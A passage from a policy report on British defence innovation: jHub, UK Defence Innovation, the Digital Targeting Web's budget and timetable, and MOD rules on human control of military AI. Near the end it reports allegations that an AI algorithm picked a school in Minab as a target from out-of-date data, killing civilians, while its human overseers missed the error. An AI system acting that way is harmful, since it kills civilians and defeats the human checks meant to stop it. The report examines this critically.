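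Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *Focus On* (2025), a post from that January, presented three recent jHub successes but described none of them as AI. EFFINGO built copies of enemy attack drones so that British forces could practise against them. SPIELBERG simulated the effects of battle in training, without live or blank rounds. ROSETTA was a nine-day immersive language course. Simulation was one of jHub's original six interests, but a language course is far from the "cutting edge digital technology" that jHub described as its business in 2018.

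The showcase is probably not a fair sample, because jHub also has a team, jHub X, that runs projects for the special forces, and these are unlikely to appear in a blog post. jHub's medical team, jHubMed, was still working with AI in 2026. ABHI's *Defence Health Innovation with jHubMed* (2026), a webinar page from the trade association for health technology, lists AI alongside diagnostics, trauma care and mental health in the team's July portfolio.

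### How many pilots lasted?

The only overall figures come from Deverell and stop in 2019. By that April, companies had sent jHub 488 proposals, about 80 per cent of them from small and medium-sized firms that did not usually supply the forces. By the time he left the command, jHub had put 41 projects through opportunity assessment. It had delivered 14 to users after an average of ten months, roughly a third of the projects assessed and 3 per cent of the proposals received. Some of the other 27 may have been unfinished when he counted.

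These numbers show that jHub was selective and that it got products to people. They do not show how many of the 14 were still in use a few years later, and jHub does not appear to have published that figure for any period. SPIELBERG is the most encouraging case, since the Army, the RAF and the MOD's police force were all using it by January 2025. The testimonials in Deverell's article come from companies that worked with jHub and from an investor, so they are weak evidence of whether the forces kept what they tried.

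Deverell said pilots fail to last because someone has to persuade the managers of existing programmes to pay for the new product out of their own budgets. If they are asked too early, they will block it before anyone has tested it, but if the innovation unit pays for too long, the product never becomes part of the normal organisation. jHub could also take people, money and the commander's attention away from those managers. Deverell never got his senior team to agree on how much innovation the command wanted in the long run.

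Staff turnover may have made this harder. A Ministry of Defence recruitment notice offered jHub fellows a 24-month assignment, with a possible extension to 36. That is long enough for a six-month pilot, but Talos has already lasted longer than the assignment.

### UK Defence Innovation

jHub was one of many such units, as the services and the MOD's central organisations had all created their own. Ministers gave UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), the body they launched in July 2025 to combine them, a protected budget of at least £400 million a year. In UK Defence Innovation's *A new era for Defence Innovation*, the new body listed its components as DASA, the head office's Defence Innovation Unit, the procurement arm's Future Capability Innovation team and the "Command Innovation Hubs".

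The Ministry of Defence's *Launch of new body to harness innovative tech* announced new teams within UKDI. A Rapid Innovation Team would use commercial dual-use technology for the most urgent operational problems, and regional teams would find small firms and university spin-outs. The Rapid Innovation Team's job is very like jHub's. In December 2025 the MOD announced £140 million from UKDI for drone and counter-drone technology, according to *Uncrewed Systems*, a question answered by Pollard (2026). That is about a third of UKDI's minimum annual budget.

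Ministers promised that UKDI would be fully operational by July 2026. The minister Luke Pollard said it had reached "initial operating capability" on the day it was launched, which suggests that this first milestone was not demanding. He repeated the July promise on 21 May 2026, but it is unclear whether UKDI kept it. UKDI was certainly operating in July. UK Defence Innovation's *UKDI launches Space to Innovate Delta Drop* (2026) invited companies to propose space technology, though it gave an "accelerator" address at the MOD's science laboratory for questions, apparently left over from DASA.

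John Healey, the Defence Secretary who launched UKDI, resigned in the summer of 2026, and his successor, Dan Jarvis, was soon replaced by Wes Streeting, as Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) recorded.

### Did jHub survive?

*MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025), by the UK technology trade association techUK, counts jHub among the bodies that UKDI had brought together. UKDI's mention of command innovation hubs suggests the same. Yet in August 2026 the government's website still described jHub as CSOC's innovation team, and an official record, *jHub Defence Innovation*, lists it as live and gives no closing date or successor.

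A later passage in techUK's article resolves most of this conflict. It explains that the commands' innovation units would continue to exist, with UKDI directing and funding their work. Later evidence supports the first point. In November 2025 Carns told Parliament that jHub was running projects for users across CSOC and "works closely with" UKDI, which suggests it was not part of UKDI. That December the command listed jHub as part of its Integrated Warfare Centre, and the health webinar of July 2026 still called it CSOC's innovation hub.

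jHub has therefore survived as a team inside the command. It is less clear who now chooses its projects and whether its panel can still fund one on the spot. If UKDI has taken over both the direction and the money, jHub has kept its name and its users but lost much of the independence that Deverell thought essential. He had wanted its head to control the funds for pilots, with only one layer of management between jHub and the commander.

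### Is one large body better than many small ones?

Pia Hüsch and Linus Terhorst, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), were cautious about the merger in RUSI's *Same, Same but Different?* (2025). They warned that UKDI might come into conflict with the units whose expertise it needed, and that too much coordination could commit the whole organisation to the same path. Separate hubs waste money by duplicating one another's work, but they also try different ideas with different suppliers. Hüsch and Terhorst wanted UKDI to tolerate some of that waste. (They also placed UKDI inside CSOC. According to techUK, it belongs to the National Armaments Director Group.)

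Hüsch and Terhorst argued that the merger gives small companies one point of contact and a clearer idea of what the forces want to buy. This matters because defence projects can take five or six years from bid to delivery, by which time a start-up may have gone out of business. They also thought that a body with a large budget at the centre of the MOD would be better placed to argue for changes to the buying rules, whereas jHub could only find quicker ways through those rules for its own projects.

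jHub's record suggests that the merger's critics have the better argument about getting pilots started. A team of ten with willing users and its own money could start trials in weeks, and central direction is unlikely to make that faster. The merger's supporters have the better argument about what happens after a pilot, because jHub lacked a reliable buyer at that stage. UKDI's £400 million could pay for a first batch of equipment, but the services or CSOC will still have to pay to staff, repair and update it for years afterwards, and give up something else to do so.

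## What is the Digital Targeting Web, and how far has it got?

The Digital Targeting Web is the MOD's plan to link the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the services, so that whoever spots a target can quickly pass it to whoever is best placed to deal with it. In the military, targeting means choosing and ranking targets, deciding what to do about each one (which may be to jam or hack it instead of bombing it) and checking the result.

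British forces began pursuing something similar to the Digital Targeting Web more than twenty years ago, under the name Network Enabled Capability. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a RUSI paper by Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, reports that one senior policymaker considered today's targeting policy "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. Other countries already have working systems. Ukraine's digital ministry said its DELTA network supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

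### Connecting what the forces already have

According to RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* (2025), the forces already own most of the technology they need, but it sits in separate systems. The Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), which lists problems for companies to help solve, likewise says that important data is scattered across networks, applications and places, with different rules about who may see it.

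In a 2026 briefing, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, illustrated the aim with a hypothetical attack on a British base on an island. A Royal Navy ship detects enemy drones and destroys some, but the others get past. The ship's data goes automatically to a nearby headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot down the remaining drones. Troops at the base receive the same information and prepare their air defences. Existing sensors and weapons would be enough for this, but the ship, headquarters, jet and base must share data that they can all read.

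The Digital Backbone, a separate programme, is meant to make that possible. Through it, Defence Digital is bringing together 11 sets of digital services. POST reported that the programme was behind schedule. One reason may be that the MOD does not fully know what systems it has, which makes them hard to connect. RUSI found that much of the department's collection of old and fragmented systems was opaque to its own officials.

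AI would mainly sort incoming data to pick out possible targets, rank them by the danger they pose and suggest how to deal with them. In one of the challenge book's scenarios, AI also redirects drones to keep watching, while people check its recommendations against the rules of engagement. According to Rozouvan (2025), in *UK SDR 2025*, a defence official described a more ambitious system in June 2025, in which AI would manage a cloud-based data system. The MOD has since asked companies to build something closer to POST's description of the web as "a decision support system for human operators".

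### Who is building it

CSOC is responsible for what the web achieves, and the National Armaments Director Group is responsible for its technical delivery. Defence Digital, which has a prominent part within the group, moved there after leaving the command, a move RUSI described as part of defence reform. According to the challenge book, the group keeps the web's overall design, while CSOC sets the boundaries between its digital services. A new Defence Targeting Enterprise Office is to coordinate work across the department, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026).

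The Army, Navy and RAF remain responsible for improving their own targeting. The RAF has NEXUS, which passes information directly between aircraft and ground units, and the Navy has its Maritime Fighting Web. CSOC therefore depends on programmes that belong to others, and RUSI found that it had only limited authority to compel them. This is awkward for CSOC, which exists partly because the services tend to put their own needs first. RUSI also thought that splitting control between CSOC and the armaments group made conflicting plans more likely, and that the Military Strategic Headquarters might have to step in with orders.

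The Army's contribution is Project ASGARD, a digital system to help soldiers find and attack targets from much further away. The Army took a prototype to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025 and plans to keep upgrading it beyond 2026. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* counted 26 companies with contracts under a scheme to develop AI software that supports the Army's targeting decisions.

A caption in *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes soldiers using the web "as part of Project Asgard" at an exercise in May 2026. POST instead describes ASGARD as one of several service projects that feed into the web, which makes more sense because ASGARD belongs to a single service. ASGARD is useful to the Army even if the rest of the web is late, but a system that works well only for soldiers could become another silo. RUSI similarly thought the whole decentralised approach was necessary to meet the 2027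 date but risked entrenching each service's own way of working.

### The dates

The MOD announced the Digital Targeting Web in May 2025. The following month, the Strategic Defence Review promised more than £1 billion for it and recommended delivering it in 2027. The government accepted the recommendation and said a "minimum viable product", a first version just good enough to use, would come in 2026.

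Officials later told companies that the objective was to increase the scale, pace and precision of targeting by 2030, RUSI reported in 2025. That is compatible with the 2027 date if the forces get a working web in 2027 and its full benefits come later. But RUSI also understood the government to have committed to full operational capability by the end of 2027, and that no longer appears to be the plan. *The Defence Investment Plan* (Ministry of Defence, 2026) lists raising the web to "its full operating capability" among the investments for 2030 to 2035. Any version delivered in 2027 will therefore be partial, and the MOD does not appear to have said publicly what that version must be able to do.

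Ministers had been cautious about the 2027 date even before the plan. When an MP asked in January 2026 whether the work was on schedule, Pollard replied that the department was "progressing plans" and would monitor them to keep delivery on track, but he did not confirm that it was on schedule.

### The money

The investment plan covers the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. These are its main sums for the web, the Backbone and projects devoted to AI.

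| Spending line | Amount over four years |
|---|---|
| Digital Backbone | £5.5 billion |
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion |
| Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce | £100 million |
| Project FRONTIER (AI applications to support decisions) and related work | £100 million |
| AI to help Army commanders make decisions | £80 million |
| AI for underwater surveillance | £20 million |

AI is also part of larger programmes, including the web itself, so the last four lines understate what the MOD will spend on AI. The MOD intends to spend at least £17 billion on the Backbone and the web combined from 2030 to 2035.

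The MOD has not made clear whether the £1.8 billion includes the £1 billion promised in 2025, but it probably does. The plan was a review of every budget line in the department, and its figure for the web appears to be a total. RUSI had reported that the web's teams would have no dedicated money until 2027, so they can have spent little of the original £1 billion before the plan began. The MOD described some other sums in the plan as new, such as £330 million to protect undersea infrastructure, but not the £1.8 billion. Rozouvan called the money "additional", but that may have been a journalist's interpretation of a large new figure. If the £1.8 billion includes the earlier promise, the plan added about £800 million.

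The £5.5 billion for the Backbone is separate, which brings the total for the web and the Backbone to £7.3 billion. The MOD listed £420 million for connectivity and infrastructure among the web's most important investments, but a minister placed it within the Backbone programme in an answer of 15 July in UK Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026). The money funds four measures to make the Backbone more resilient, including better cyber defence and encryption.

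A further £740 million is for the web itself, covering targeting, the analysis of images and maps, more reliable positioning and timing data, and a cloud for secret information. This money probably comes from the £1.8 billion. If so, more than half of the web's funding has no published breakdown.

### Had the first elements arrived by December 2026?

The MOD does not appear to have announced a minimum viable product for the Digital Targeting Web by early December. On 3 November, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* still described the 2026 version as a commitment, which the MOD had until the end of December to meet.

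Parts of the web had worked in trials by then. Air Vice-Marshal Simon Strasdin, director of the command's Integrated Warfare Centre, told the defence publisher Janes in March that a first version had been tested in Norway with the UK Commando Force. He promised an "incremental uplift" by the end of the year. The secret cloud, which the MOD calls the foundation of the web, was also due to have a usable first version later in 2026, though RUSI thought it had already missed two deadlines.

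The promise is loose enough that the MOD could keep it by delivering very little. In a written answer reported by Allison (2026) in the UK Defence Journal, Pollard treated "the first elements" and a "Minimum Viable Product" as the same thing, so one modest piece of software might count. Rear Admiral Paul Stroude, the command's director of capability, had set a more useful standard in September 2025, when he said the early priorities included deployable computing platforms and links to NEXUS and the Navy's Strike Net. An outsider could in principle check those by asking whether a deployed headquarters can use data from both NEXUS and Strike Net.

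### The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce

The web will take years, and the MOD wants some AI in use sooner. In June 2026 it announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID), which brings technical staff, military tacticians and scientists together with companies. The taskforce will work in sprints of six to nine months to speed up existing projects and start new ones. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, so it doesn't have to go through CSOC or the armaments group.

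Its £100 million is for four kinds of work:

- automating parts of military planning
- controlling swarms of uncrewed systems
- combining intelligence from many sources
- understanding the electromagnetic environment when an enemy is jamming or disrupting it

The plan gives CSOC no special role in the taskforce. CSOC is one of the military commands that set the taskforce's priorities, alongside the three services. It is likely to be one of the main users, because its own bodies do three of the four kinds of work. The MOD put its quickest AI project directly under the Chief of the Defence Staff even though it already had a joint command working on the same problems.

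The taskforce's £100 million over four years is small compared with the web's budget and would cover little of the cost of equipping whole forces. It is better suited to finding out what works. The services and CSOC would then have to pay for wider use, the stage at which many of jHub's projects ran into difficulty.

### How would anyone know whether the web had worked?

The most serious criticism in a 2025 RUSI commentary by Noah Sylvia and Major Laurence Thomson was that nobody could tell how far the Digital Targeting Web had got. They pointed out that the web was neither a project nor a programme, so it had no end state or defined results, and officials could say only that the forces were more integrated than before. Sylvia and Thomson accepted that software needs room to change, but they objected to treating flexibility as a reason not to measure anything.

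The MOD says the web is not that kind of purchase. In February 2026 Pollard told the Conservative MP Ben Obese-Jecty, who had asked for a timetable, that the web was "an interconnected ecosystem of systems, processes, and capabilities" and its development "an ongoing, iterative process". This is a good reason for not fixing a final design or a last delivery date, but it does not answer RUSI, because the MOD could still measure the system every year as it changes. It could record how long a sensor's report takes to reach a decision-maker, how many of the services' systems share data, and how often the software mistakes one thing for another.

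Officials do seem to have considered one measure. Slides for an industry day in March 2026 mentioned a goal of "XX targets in XX time". Tollast and colleagues quoted this as a warning, arguing that pursuing such a number could make forces more lethal while leaving too little room for the judgement needed to win a war. They observed that American and Israeli forces had struck targets in Iran and Gaza at historic speed and scale without, so far, achieving a clear strategic victory.

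Sylvia co-wrote both papers, and their arguments are more compatible than they first appear. A count of targets measures how busy a force is. To judge whether the web works well, the MOD would also need to know how many of those targets were correct, how many civilians the strikes harmed and whether hitting the targets helped the campaign.

By November 2026 Sylvia was more positive. In the later RUSI paper he found that the web had made significant progress and had "strong foundations", though gaps remained. He also accepted that it was never meant to deliver a single product. He set his own benchmarks for organisation, technology, trust and operational focus. He still wanted the web's leaders to have more authority and the MOD to publish its technical standards. The original criticism seems to have been right, since a think tank had to supply the benchmarks.

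The MOD must publish its first annual report on the investment plan by July 2027, which will give one chance to judge the web's progress. Another is NATO's exercise Steadfast Defender the same year, which RUSI expected to show whether British forces could share targeting data across the services.

### The rules on people and testing

The MOD has had a general ethical policy on AI since June 2022, when it published five principles. They require it to consider the effects of AI on people, keep humans clearly responsible, make sure users understand a system well enough, reduce bias and harm, and make systems reliable. In November 2024 it turned these principles into instructions for its staff in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. The directive covers testing and assurance throughout a system's life, because software that was safe when it entered service may not be safe after an update or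 in a different place.

For weapons, the policy is "meaningful human control". In practice, the MOD requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that identify, select and attack targets. POST reported that Britain does not currently use lethal weapons that act without human intervention. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against such weapons, called the policy's wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That goes a little too far, since the policy rules out having no human involvement. But it leaves open whether a person must examine each target or may approve a type of target in advance, which would matter a great deal in a fast-moving battle.

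In the investment plan, the Ministry of Defence promised a new strategic approach to AI and clear policy frameworks for dependable AI and its responsible use. It is unclear whether any of these had appeared by December 2026.

The challenge book shows how some existing rules are meant to apply to the web. AI must operate within the law on targeting, and the system must keep records that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trace how a decision was made. The book also requires humans to "remain in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". The MOD almost certainly meant that AI would do the augmenting, because the scenario below that sentence has people checking the AI's output, but the literal wording gives the decisions to the machine.

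The slides from March 2026 are harder to explain away because one of their principles was "automation by default, human by exception". This could refer mainly to moving and sorting data, where automation is sensible, but Tollast and colleagues found that people who work in targeting did not share a clear understanding of how their roles would change. They also noted that a drone could check a target found by a satellite and send its coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no person involved. If automation is the default, someone has to justify putting a person back into that sequence.

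Another principle was that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues replied that safeguards add steps and therefore take time. Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales funded their research, so it is unlikely to reflect hostility to military technology. The MOD is partly right, because software can compare a target with a list of protected sites much faster than a lawyer with a document can. But a safeguard must also be able to stop an attack, or delay it while someone finds out more, and it can't do that if it may never constrain the tempo.

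The challenge book's material on testing is mostly questions for companies. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) asked how to test data models and how to keep approving a system that constantly changes. It wanted automatic reviews of each update, so that the people responsible for safety would not have to rely on long paper-based checks. These are sensible requests, but they show that in 2026 the MOD had a directive requiring dependable AI and was still looking for ways to demonstrate that the AI in the web was dependable.

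A strike on a school in Minab during the war in Iran shows why testing the software alone would not be enough. The attack reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes allegations that an AI algorithm identified the target from out-of-date information and that the people overseeing it missed the mistake. A network that shares data faster can also spread errors in that data faster. Testing therefore also has to cover the age and quality of the data, and whether a tired officer with little time would notice an error.

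Cole and Wilkinson want testing to be mandatory and the government to be more open about how it uses military AI. JSP 936 already binds the MOD's staff, so openness is the larger gap. The MOD does not appear to have published test results for either ASGARD or the Digital Targeting Web, even in redacted form.
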